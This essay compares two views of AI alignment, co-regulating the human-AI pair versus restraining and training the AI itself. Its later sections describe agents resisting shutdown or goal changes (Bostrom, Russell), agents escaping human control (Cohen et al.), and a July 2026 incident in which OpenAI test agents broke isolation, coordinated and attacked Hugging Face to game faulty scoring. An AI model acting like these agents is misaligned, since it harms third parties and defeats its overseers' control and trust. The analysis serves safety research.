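# AI alignment through co-regulation of the human-AI system

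## Two pictures of AI safety: an outside agent or one joint system

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act on the intentions and values people want it to act on. Most researchers treat the system as a separate agent that developers build and then have to restrain, watch or train. A smaller group, drawing on psychology and the philosophy of mind, argues that researchers should aim to make the person and the AI system safe together, because people now do so much of their thinking with these systems.

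Suppose a grants officer at a small charity uses the same AI assistant all day. She asks it to find research on an applicant's project, reads its summary and has it draft the recommendation. When two applicants look equally good, she asks it which it would fund. One day the summary leaves out an evaluation that found the project had no effect. She doesn't notice, and the charity funds the project.

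In the first picture, the assistant failed, and the safety questions are about it. Did it miss the evaluation or withhold it? Would it do the same to other users? Could the developer have caught the fault in testing, or trained it out? How much worse would things have been if the assistant could make payments itself? Here the officer is seen as the victim, or perhaps as a last check that happened to fail.

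On the second picture, the officer and the assistant failed together. The previous forty summaries had been fine, so she had stopped opening the sources. If the assistant adapts to its user, her approval of short, confident summaries may have made the later ones shorter and more confident. On this picture, it matters whether the pair would ever have caught the omission, and whether the officer could still judge an application when the service was down.

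### What "external constraint" covers

The first picture is motivated by the control problem, which is how to keep a capable AI system from pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026), the fullest statement of the second picture, describes this problem in two ways. In the first, the AI system changes its goals and may then act against what people intended. In the second, it pursues misaligned objectives, whether or not they ever changed. The second description is broader and more useful, since a system can have the wrong goal from the start.

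An AI system can be aligned without being under control, or under control without being aligned. An assistant that misreads a request is badly aligned on that occasion, but nobody has lost control of it. A system with bad goals on a computer with no network connection isn't aligned at all, but it is under control for as long as the isolation holds.

Gutoreva and colleagues use "external constraint" for the safety measures that go with the first picture. The term conflates at least three things: limits, oversight and training.

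Limits restrict what the AI system can do. The charity might let the assistant read applications but not access the bank account. This limit works whatever the assistant is disposed to do, as long as it can't get around the limit, but it doesn't stop the assistant from writing a bad summary.

Oversight means checking what the system does and stepping in when something is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe its purpose as catching harmful behaviour before it spreads through training, evaluation and deployment. Software can do part of the checking, but they write that oversight at present "bottoms out in human judgement".

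Training shapes what the system is disposed to do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also train models to follow written principles and filter the text that models learn from. Gutoreva and colleagues list specifying an objective among the standard remedies, and this mostly belongs under training too, because developers usually give a model its objective by training it.

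In practice, these measures depend on one another. People supply many of the ratings used in training, so a rater who is short of time can pass mistakes on to the model. Shi and colleagues warn that hurried or inconsistent supervision rewards behaviour that only appears good.

"External" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the AI system is outside the person, or that the restraint is outside the AI system. A block on payments is external in both senses. Training is external only in the first sense, because the assistant is still separate from the officer but the result of training is inside the model, in the numbers that determine its answers. The reverse is also possible, since someone could believe that the assistant has become part of how the officer thinks and still want the payment block, much as people give a friend their car keys before a party. So an argument that AI is no longer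 outside its users doesn't by itself show that restraints on it are useless, and a restraint that works doesn't show where the user's mind ends.

### Where the joint picture comes from

The idea of studying people and their tools together is much older than chatbots. Its most modest part is cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define as using physical action to change what a task requires so that it takes less mental effort. Tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone are both examples. One can accept that people offload in this way without believing that the phone is part of its owner. The officer who asks for a summary instead of reading nine reports is also offloading, on a larger scale.

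The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) went further in *The extended mind*. Their thesis, also called the extended mind, is that things outside the brain can be parts of a person's mind. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. If the same turning happened inside the skull, everyone would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to withhold the word because it happens on a screen.

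Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They then imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, whose notebook has the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to the wrong street, and on their account he had a different belief from Otto all along.

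Clark and Chalmers call an arrangement like Otto's a coupled system. A person and an outside thing influence each other and jointly govern behaviour, and removing the outside thing lowers the person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. Likewise, a coupled human-AI system is a person and an AI system that continually influence each other, studied as one unit. Clark and Chalmers also conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as organism and notebook together, so interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Philosophers still dispute the extended mind thesis, and Clark and Chalmers themselves believed it to different degrees.

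Otto's notebook extends one man's mind, but the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied thinking as the work of a whole system rather than of one person. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) examines how an airliner's cockpit, including its pilots and instruments, remembers the speeds it needs for landing. As the aircraft slows down, the crew must extend panels on its wings at the right moments or risk a stall, and the right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. In the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, one pilot reads the weight off a display, opens a booklet at the card for that weight and props it where both pilots can see it. The card for 122,000 pounds lists speeds from 227 knots with the panels in to 128 knots for landing. The crew then slides small markers round the edge of both airspeed dials to match the card. They do this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they have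 time to spare.

Hutchins's approach, called distributed cognition, treats thinking as spread over people, tools and surroundings, and studies them together. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh define a cognitive process by the working relations among its parts, wherever those parts are. In the cockpit, much of the safety comes from these relations. Choosing the right weight also chooses the right speeds, because one card shows both. The card normally sits a few inches from the weight display, so a wrong card is easy to spot, and before landing each pilot compares the markers with the other pilot's dial and with the card. Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. Testing only the pilots' memories, or only the dials, would miss most of the reason for this.

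Engineers who studied control rooms and early expert software came to a similar view. In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods described a human and a machine as a single cognitive system, which they later called a joint cognitive system. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) reports their later definition, which is very wide. It covers a person or intelligent device, plus any other people, devices, objects or rules used in the work, so a checklist would count as part of the system.

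Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, applied this to machines that give advice. He described a hypothetical program that asks its user for data and offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. Designers of such a program judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct. That leaves the user to supply data and filter out bad solutions, with little help in recognizing them. The user is responsible for the result but in practice can only accept or reject what the program offers. Woods saw a danger that people in that position would either reject the machine every time or stop deciding for themselves. He also asked how they would stay able to spot wrong answers without regular practice at solving problems themselves. He proposed judging the human and machine as a pair, which should do better than either could alone. He noted that a badly designed pair can do worse than the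 machine by itself.

A joint system is not necessarily a good one. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) applies the joint-system view to large language models, and also reports Aagaard's criticism of a "dogma of harmony", in which writers on extended minds too readily assume that people and their technology work well together. Many people, for example, pick up their phones against their better judgment.

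### Feedback and co-regulation

An assistant in daily use and its user influence each other, whereas a printed reference book influences its reader without being changed in return. This mutual influence is feedback, which a textbook summary from Caltech defines as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems (systems that change over time) connected so that each influences the other. The resulting circle of influence is called a feedback loop. In a room with a thermostat, the temperature switches the heater on or off, the heater changes the temperature, and the room settles near the chosen setting. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker also forms a loop, but the sound builds into a howl. In the grants office, the assistant's drafts shape the officer's idea of a good recommendation, while her edits and follow-up questions shape the next draft. One would have to find out whether that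 loop is more like the thermostat's or the microphone's.

"Co-regulation" comes from the study of families. Maccoby (1984), in *Middle Childhood in the Context of the Family*, used it for children between about 6 and 12. She suggested that the handover of control from parent to child, usually assumed to be gradual, includes an intermediate stage in which parents keep general supervision while the child governs his or her own behaviour from moment to moment. Children have to tell their parents where they are and what has gone wrong, and parents have to keep up with events they can't see. Parents must also build the child's ability to manage without them. Maccoby put the main shift to real independence at about age 12, though she called the evidence for this meager.

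Later psychologists made the idea more symmetrical. In *Coregulation*, Bornstein and Esposito (2023) use the term for two partners continually adjusting to each other's behaviour and biology. Crying babies calm down and their heart rhythm changes measurably when their mothers carry them, and mothers' heart rates are lower while they breastfeed. Bornstein and Esposito hold that children develop the capacity to regulate themselves through exchanges like these. Many of the studies are correlational, as they acknowledge, so it is often hard to tell who is regulating whom.

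Research on adult couples emphasizes stability. *Modernizing Relationship Therapy through Social Thermoregulation Theory* quotes a definition in which the two-way link between partners' feelings, expressions and bodily states helps keep both partners steady. *Exploring Physiological Linkage in Same-Sex Male Couples* describes co-regulation as feedback loops that return people to a baseline after a disturbance.

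Gutoreva and colleagues define the AI version, "cognitive co-regulation", as a dynamic in which human and AI shape each other's thinking and neither fully controls the outcome. Mutual shaping alone would also describe the howling loudspeaker. The psychologists' idea also includes a steady state that the partners return to or a standard that one of them monitors, and safety depends on this part. Co-regulation in a human-AI system is therefore the mutual adjustment by which a person and an AI system keep their joint thinking within acceptable bounds. In Maccoby's families the parents set the bounds, but it is much less obvious who sets them for a grants officer and her assistant, or which of the two is in the parent's place.

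### Four positions

Gutoreva and colleagues hold that alignment must come from designing the human-AI system so that the person and the AI regulate each other, and that an AI system in sustained use should be modelled as part of its user's cognition. Their main opponents hold that safety has to come from limiting, overseeing and training the AI system itself. Advocates of bidirectional alignment treat the person and the AI system as separate but want both to adapt. Others want to keep the feedback loop between the person and the AI system out of harmful states with a safety filter, which checks the AI system's next action for future harm and replaces it if necessary.

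## The argument for co-regulation and for AI as part of the self

Gutoreva and colleagues argue for co-regulation in four steps:

1. AI systems now take part in how people direct their attention, frame their options and choose between them.
2. The self has no fixed boundary. What belongs to it changes with what it is coupled to.
3. So when an AI system shapes what a person sees, how the alternatives look and when a decision comes up, misalignment is a property of the person and the AI system as a whole.
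4. Safety therefore can't come from constraining the AI system as an outside agent. Designers have to build the whole human-AI system so that its parts regulate each other.

The argument is most persuasive when nothing is wrong with the AI system. Suppose the grants officer's assistant passes all its developer's tests. It never deceives her, it has no access to the bank account, and its summaries are as good as a careful colleague's. After two years, she may still have changed in ways that no test of the assistant alone would reveal. She may have lost the ability to read an evaluation critically, and she may have come to think that a good project is one that summarizes well.

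### System 0

Much of the case for the first step concerns what happens before a person starts thinking about a decision. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva became interested in this while looking for somewhere to have dinner in Los Angeles. According to *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* in Communications of the ACM, he and a colleague both opened Google Maps. Each could choose freely from the restaurants he saw, but their lists were very different because the app had tailored each map to its owner's past use.

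Riva and his co-authors called this layer System 0. The name builds on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, analytical thinking (System 2). System 0 is AI that filters and frames information before either kind of thinking begins. *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a "preprocessor" that shapes what the other two systems work with. *AI Is Changing the Way We Think* (Riva and Chiriatti, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing a restaurant on the review site Yelp. The person reacts intuitively to the photos and compares the reviews and prices analytically, but software has already tailored the recommendations to that person.

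A year later, Chiriatti, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues (2025) argued in *System 0* that such AI meets the main conditions for being an extension of the mind, including reliability, trust and adaptation to the individual. They also saw a paradox, since AI that expands what people can think about may also narrow their thinking by flattering them and amplifying their biases.

Writers on System 0 haven't always agreed on what it includes. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) counts all external supports for thinking, including media. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues define it more narrowly in *Before You Think* (2026). Under their definition, a full System 0 learns from the individual user's behaviour, becomes integrated into how that user thinks, and selects what deserves the user's attention. A newspaper also selects information, but all its readers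 get the same selection and know where it came from. *Before You Think* treats System 0 as a matter of degree and says that not all current AI qualifies.

By this stricter test, a personalized news feed fits better than a chatbot. The feed selects its items before the reader asks for anything, while a chatbot's user normally starts with a question. The distinction isn't sharp, since Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also count AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Gutoreva and colleagues illustrate System 0 with recommendation systems but developed most of their claims with chatbots in mind.

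They also say that conventional oversight can't reach this level, which is a good point about the individual user. The officer can check a claim in a summary, but she can't check an evaluation that the summary left out, because she doesn't know it exists. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues add that the more smoothly an AI system fits into someone's work, the harder its influence is to detect.

But others may still be able to detect it. Riva noticed the filtering by looking at two phones side by side. An auditor could make the same comparison with thousands of invented user profiles, and a developer can inspect the ranking software and change it. Such comparisons wouldn't show whether the filtering had changed how a particular person thinks. That would require studying the person as well, and the claim is right about this part.

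Other researchers doubt that System 0 is a third system of the mind. Julian Jara-Ettinger, a psychologist and computer scientist at Yale, told Communications of the ACM that people without System 2 would have a fundamentally different kind of mind. He asked whether people who don't use ChatGPT are so different from those who do. Gutoreva and colleagues call System 0 a theoretical proposal that has not yet been directly validated by empirical evidence. The first step of their argument can hold even if System 0 is not a third system, because software that picks the restaurants still takes part in the choice.

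### A self whose boundary can move

Gutoreva and colleagues draw on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the biologist Michael Levin for their claim about the self. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Damasio described the self as something that the brain keeps producing as it registers how encounters with objects change the body. This makes the self a process, but Damasio tied that process to the living body, so his account gives little reason to include software in the self.

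Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, defines a self as the set of parts that work toward particular goals. A healthy cell exchanges signals with its neighbours, which allows it to help maintain an organ that can outlast it by decades. In cancer, cells disconnect from this signalling network and go back to looking after themselves. Levin argues that these cells are no more selfish than before, but that the self they work for has shrunk from a whole body to a single cell.

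The experiments he describes are the best analogy for the co-regulation argument. Researchers made pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles behave like spreading cancer by changing the voltage across the membranes of a particular group of cells. In other experiments, changing the voltage in the opposite direction stopped human cancer genes from causing tumours. So whether a part behaves well depends on its connections to the rest of the system as well as on its own condition. If AI systems are like this, a developer who examines only the model may miss both the cause of a failure and how to fix it.

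Levin's definition also creates a problem for the argument. On his account, a part belongs to a self because it works toward that self's goals, not just because it is closely connected to it. The officer's assistant could adapt to her very well but also steer her toward whatever keeps the charity subscribed. To that extent, it would be more like the tumour than the healthy cell. It would have to work toward her goals to count as part of her, so calling it part of her can't make it aligned.

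Levin allows selves to nest and overlap, and their goals to conflict. The officer and the assistant could then be one self for the purpose of processing the applications and two for other purposes. This description seems reasonable, but it leaves open whose goals prevail when they conflict. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues use the term "cognitive colonization" for the worrying case in which outsiders' goals enter a person's own thinking through AI.

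Gutoreva and colleagues distinguish three stages in people's relations with AI, which can be a tool, a social agent or part of the self. The officer might go through all three. When the assistant converts a file for her, it is a tool, and she only needs to know whether it works. When she asks it which applicant it would fund, she is treating it as a social agent, and she can ask whether it knows the subject and whether it could have a reason to mislead her, as she would with a colleague. A year later, she may have adopted its idea of a good application as her own and question it no more than she questions her memory. Mistakes are hardest to catch at this last stage, because people rarely test their own thoughts or argue with them as they do with tools and colleagues.

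The evidence that people reach the last stage is mixed. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues point to drivers who treat a navigation app's route as the way to get there rather than as advice. But they also cite a study in which people claimed authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that it was theirs, so those people could apparently still tell the AI system's contribution from their own.

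Gutoreva had written about AI and identity before, with less alarm. Her review *Sharing Identity with AI Systems* (2024) presents better coordination and efficiency as the main advantages of a shared identity with AI. People work together better when someone highlights what they have in common, and she suggested that the same might be true of a person and an AI system. *The Intercepted Self* examines a related question, how AI that predicts people's tastes and acts for them might change their relation to themselves. *Human-AI identity coupling is emergent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that groups form identities through shared memory, and that some mixing of human and AI identity is likely as AI becomes part of how groups remember.

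### Symbiotic cognition

Gutoreva and colleagues argue for what they call symbiotic cognition, in which a human and an AI form a unit whose parts do complementary work and constrain each other. People keep control of the goals, the norms and the final judgment. AI finds patterns and draws probabilistic inferences at a scale people can't manage. In the grants office, the assistant might compare an application with 5,000 earlier ones and estimate its chances of success, while the officer decides whether the charity should fund a project that is likely to fail but would matter a great deal if it worked.

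The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider expressed this hope in 1960, when he proposed "man-computer symbiosis". *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* recounts his prediction of a "very close coupling" between the partners. He too left the goals and the evaluation to people.

"Symbiotic cognition" originally had a narrower meaning. The philosopher Marc Slors introduced the term in *From Notebooks to Institutions* (2020) to describe people whose thinking depends on one another. (Gutoreva and colleagues mistakenly credit that paper to Michael Kirchhoff.) One of his examples is how he and his wife plan a holiday. She handles the tickets and decides what to see, while he navigates and books the hotels, so each gets a complete holiday for about half the effort. This works because each expects the other to do their share, and this expectation is a norm as well as a prediction.

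Slors put notebooks and smartphones in a separate category because the extension goes only one way, as when Otto's notebook extends Otto's mind. Slors even left out teachers and their students, because he thought that help, too, goes only one way.

An AI assistant falls somewhere between Slors's wife and Otto's notebook. It responds to the officer, and her corrections change what it writes next. But it gets nearly all its abilities from its developer, and it has none of a spouse's obligations to her. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that they have extended the term, but their extension loses the mutual obligations that made the partners reliable in Slors's account. They need something else to make the AI system reliable, and the obvious candidates are the developer's training and testing, which are external constraints.

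The division of labour is also hard to reconcile with System 0. If an AI system selects what the officer sees, its choice of patterns has already influenced the judgment she is supposed to keep. The division is therefore doubtful as a description of how people use AI today. It makes more sense as a goal for designers, who would have to protect her judgment deliberately.

### Delegation with and without structure

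Two of the four risks that most concern Gutoreva and colleagues are deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they stop practising it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations without enough checking. Automation bias gets worse when people are busy or short of time.

Gutoreva and colleagues also describe a transfer of epistemic authority, in which the person stops judging whether a source deserves to be believed and leaves that to the AI system too. The officer no longer asks whether an evaluation came from an independent university or from the applicant's own staff, because she assumes the assistant has checked. They consider this worse than offloading memory, because she gives up some of her epistemic agency, which is her capacity to evaluate, monitor and answer for what she comes to believe.

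The remaining risk is that AI becomes a kind of oracle for everyone. A search engine returns a list of competing sources, so its users can see that the sources differ and have to choose among them. A chatbot searches, selects and summarizes in one step and gives a single answer. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that its users still feel that they understand, because they always get an explanation, but lose the ability to audit that explanation. Many chatbots now attach links to their answers, which help users check what went into an answer but do little to show what the chatbot left out.

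Gutoreva and colleagues blame these harms on unstructured delegation, not on delegation itself. Delegation is structured when, for example, the AI system shows the sources of its claims and prompts the user to verify them when the stakes are high. They borrow a distinction from decision theory between two ways of relying on AI badly. People can delegate too often or too rarely, or they can delegate about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Suppose 10 of the officer's next 100 summaries contain a serious omission and she has time to check 10. If she picks them at random, she will on average catch one and miss nine. She would catch more if she checked more summaries or had some sign of which ones to check.

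This diagnosis fits automation bias well but deskilling less well, because an officer who never reads evaluations gets no practice reading them, however clearly the assistant shows its sources. To keep the skill, she has to delegate less and read some evaluations herself. The diagnosis also fits centralization less well, because a million careful people who rely on the same three chatbots still get their information through only those three.

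### Three objections and the replies

Gutoreva and colleagues answer three objections to their view. One is that co-regulation takes two partners with goals of their own, whereas an AI system only produces output by statistical means. They reply that they are describing how the pair functions, so they don't need to settle whether AI has real intentions. They are right about the feedback loop, since a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room without having intentions.

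But their opponents can reply that if an AI system can function as a partner without real intentions, it can also function as an adversary without them, so the control problem remains. Gutoreva and colleagues also appeal to research by Nick Chater and colleagues on how people coordinate by imagining what they would agree to if they could negotiate. A partner who can do this is much more sophisticated than a thermostat, and someone would still have to show that AI systems do something equivalent.

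A more serious objection is that engineers already have a theory of how people should supervise machines. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out types and levels of automation to help designers choose how much a machine should do by itself at each stage of a task. With a suitable level of automation and well-calibrated trust, the human supervisor can stay in control. Gutoreva and colleagues reply that modern AI agents carry out long, multi-step tasks, and that supervision can break down before anyone can restore it. They add that the AI system changes the thinking a person would use to supervise it.

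They cite *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, on the breakdown of supervision. The article is about AI agents that plan over long periods much better than people do. If developers give such an agent the goal of maximizing its reward, and people may at some point withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to escape human control. Cohen and colleagues don't expect testing to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Michael Cohen was a fellow, explains part of the difficulty: a test of whether an AI system would try to escape human control might give it the opportunity to do so.

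Cohen and colleagues argue that developers "should not be permitted to build" sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. So the article supports the claim that supervision can fail, but its remedy is the strictest form of external constraint. It is also hard to see how co-regulation would help, because an agent with a reason to deceive its supervisor would have the same reason to deceive its partner.

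The point about the supervisor's thinking is better, and it doesn't depend on the *Science* article. An officer who can no longer read evaluations can't supervise a program that summarizes them. But her loss of skill is as much a reason to repair supervision as to replace it, since she could practise reading evaluations, or the charity could have a second person read a sample of the originals.

The last objection is that real coordination needs symmetry, with both partners sharing a goal and adapting to each other at a similar speed, and that people and AI systems don't do this. Gutoreva and colleagues answer that people often coordinate well on unequal terms, as experts do with novices. The parents and children in Maccoby's work would be another example. These cases are enough to show that symmetry isn't necessary.

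It doesn't show that every asymmetry is harmless. A parent or an expert usually wants the arrangement to work and adjusts to the particular child or novice. The assistant can adjust to the officer during a conversation, and perhaps by keeping notes about her, but the underlying model typically changes only when its developer updates it for many users at once. So the developer, which has never met her, does some of the regulating. Gutoreva and colleagues say that symmetry and asymmetry emerge from the interaction itself, but they overlook the developer's role outside it.

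### The strong claim and the weak claim

Gutoreva and colleagues sometimes claim that external constraint cannot secure safety, so alignment has to come from co-regulation instead. At other times they make the weaker claim that external constraint is not enough, so alignment needs co-regulation as well.

In their abstract, they make the strong claim that safety and alignment "cannot be achieved by constraining an external system". Elsewhere they seem to hold only the weak one. They include oversight mechanisms among the things that would specify a co-regulated system, although they class oversight as an external measure. They also ask researchers to "extend" alignment theory to the coupled system, which is odd if the existing theory can't work.

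The four steps don't establish the strong claim. Even if a failure belongs to the whole system, changing one part may fix it. A loudspeaker's howl comes from the whole loop of microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker, but turning down the amplifier stops it. Some failures have little to do with the user's thinking. If the officer leaves an AI agent running overnight and it tries to empty the charity's account, a block on payments will stop it.

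The weak claim is much better supported, and deskilling is the best evidence for it. An assistant could be honest, accurate and well contained, and the officer could still lose her ability to judge applications. Developers might respond by training assistants to make their users practise. But they would have to test the users to find out whether this worked, so they would already be treating the person and the AI system as something to make safe together.

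The step about the self adds little support to either claim. Hutchins could explain the safety of a cockpit by the relations among pilots, cards and dials without deciding where anyone's self ended. The officer would still be out of practice even if the self stopped at the skin. The idea that AI is part of the self may explain why she doesn't notice, but the case for looking at the whole system doesn't depend on it.

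Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that their framework and the model of symbiotic cognition "have not been directly validated", and that researchers still lack ways to measure co-regulation or the transfer of epistemic authority. They consider the framework descriptive rather than explanatory until experiments can isolate these processes. They add that the continuous, two-way integration they assume may occur only with sustained use, or only for some tasks and some people. They also warn that claims developed mainly for chatbots may not carry over to agents that work on long tasks by themselves, although their reply about supervisory control relies on such agents.

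## The argument for restraining and training the AI itself

People who want to restrain and train the AI itself usually start from agents that act on their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave their argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a more capable system won't automatically have better goals. He also argued that some intermediate aims help with nearly every goal. Suppose a charity tells an AI agent to process as many grant applications as possible. The agent will process fewer if someone switches it off, rewrites its goal or takes away its computers, so it has a reason to prevent all three even if it feels no fear or ambition.

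This argument doesn't depend on the user. Even if the grants officer were alert, skilled and suspicious, the agent would still have the same reason to resist her. Bostrom added that a weak system with a wrong goal may do best by behaving well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, so a good record is only weak evidence that its goal is right. He proposed controlling what the system can do and shaping its goals, which roughly correspond to limits and training. He thought limits could only be a temporary measure.

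The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. Even a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since drawn a much more alarming conclusion. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with something like today's methods. They argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. Their conclusion depends on all four claims. But restraint is already worth having if a goal-directed system with a wrong objective has reasons to resist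 correction, and this more modest claim doesn't depend on most of the four.

### Assistance games

Russell's remedy is surprisingly similar to the joint picture. In an assistance game, which he developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, a person and a machine are players who receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants. She knows what that is, but the machine starts out uncertain and learns by watching her. Each player's best move depends on the other's. For example, the person may do better by demonstrating a task instructively than by doing it as well as she can.

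The same researchers used a game of this kind to explain why a machine might let someone switch it off. Suppose the officer's assistant could make a payment by itself. It estimates a 70% chance that she would want the payment, which would then be worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that she wouldn't, in which case it would cost 10. The assistant has three options:

- It can pay at once, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average.
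- It can do nothing, which is worth 0.
- It can ask her. If she always judges correctly, she allows the good payment and blocks the bad one, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The assistant does best by asking. In general, if *U* is the uncertain value of an action to the user, asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the better of acting without asking and doing nothing. The advantage comes from the assistant's uncertainty. If it were sure what the user wanted, it would gain nothing by asking and would lose this reason to accept correction.

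The value of asking also depends on her judgment. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the payment is good or bad, asking is worth 7 − 10*e*. If she is wrong more than 30% of the time, the assistant does better by paying without asking. If she approves everything, asking is worth 4, the same as not asking. So automation bias would remove the machine's reason to defer, even in a model Russell designed to keep machines deferential.

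Still, the machine does most of the adjusting. Its designers decide how it learns, when it asks and when it defers. They don't design anything for the officer, and her preferences are fixed in the basic model. Russell knew that AI can change people, and argued that a recommendation system built to maximize clicks may do better by making its users more predictable than by learning what they already like. But he treated this as another case of a wrong objective, which engineers could correct.

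This explanation fits a news feed that gains from changing its readers well. It fits the officer's loss of skill less well, because she could get out of practice even with an assistant designed only to help her. Russell could answer that a full understanding of her preferences would include her wish to keep the skill. But the assistant would have to learn of that wish mostly from her behaviour, and she delegates every day.

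### Absent partners and untrustworthy ones

Co-regulation requires a person to take part alongside the AI system. If the officer sets an agent to work through 5,000 applications overnight, it makes its decisions while she is asleep. The difficulty is greater in training, when a model acts many times before it has any users. If a bad goal forms then, there is not yet a relationship that could correct it.

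When a partner is present, closeness has its own risks. Gutoreva and colleagues describe users who take AI-generated preferences and ways of reasoning into their picture of themselves. They also discuss digital twins, continuously updated models of individual people, and expect that personal assistants may merge with them. Such a system would both predict and influence how its user thinks. This knowledge would help an assistant that shares the officer's goals, but it would give one with different goals nearly everything it needed to manipulate the officer.

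Gutoreva and colleagues see some of this danger. They write that human sovereignty now depends on "the active preservation of cognitive boundaries", which is in tension with a proposal to model AI as part of the self. They could reply that people are already growing close to these systems, whatever theorists recommend, and that a person who has long worked with a system is better placed to notice when something is wrong. But her familiarity only helps if the system isn't adapting to what she notices. Someone has to establish that first, and it is probably safer to do so before she depends on the system.

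### The July 2026 break-in

Both sides can test their views against an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

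Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, but they still tried to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test the full extent of the risk.

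The agents knew the attack was outside their assignment, but more than 90% of the 533 active on their message board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in. Redwood Research attributes this partly to a belief that the group's research would be useful and partly to a general inclination to help their "peers".

This fits Bostrom's argument fairly well, since the agents sought information and access to help with a goal. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which one would not expect from a system that simply protects its own objective. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) also reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that they were trying to fool a scoring program.

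Co-regulation between a user and an assistant would not have affected this, because no user was thinking with these agents. The agents did regulate one another by assigning work and developing signals to wait or stop, although their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. But OpenAI had to set the bounds on their behaviour, because agents can adjust to one another quite well and still pursue something that nobody responsible for them wants.

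A wider view of the joint system is more useful, and Woods would probably have treated the staff, the faulty tests and the agents as a single system. Someone could have checked more carefully that the tasks were possible, and the agents could have had an approved way to report that a task looked broken. Either change might have removed much of the reason to cheat. But both were up to the developer, and a reporting channel works only if training has made the agents willing to report failure and stop.

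The incident was also a failure of external constraint, since OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and they got out. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July case is therefore good evidence that somebody needs to restrain such systems, but it also raises worries about how well developers can do it.

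### What developers can test

Advocates of restraint can still point out that developers can find a broken limit, repair it and test it again. OpenAI has tried to do this. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out work on more secure research environments, on closer monitoring of models' written reasoning and on alignment research. This work includes a limit, oversight and research that feeds into training, so the company wasn't relying on isolation alone.

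By November OpenAI had arranged its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models during research, testing their alignment and watching their behaviour when staff begin to use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

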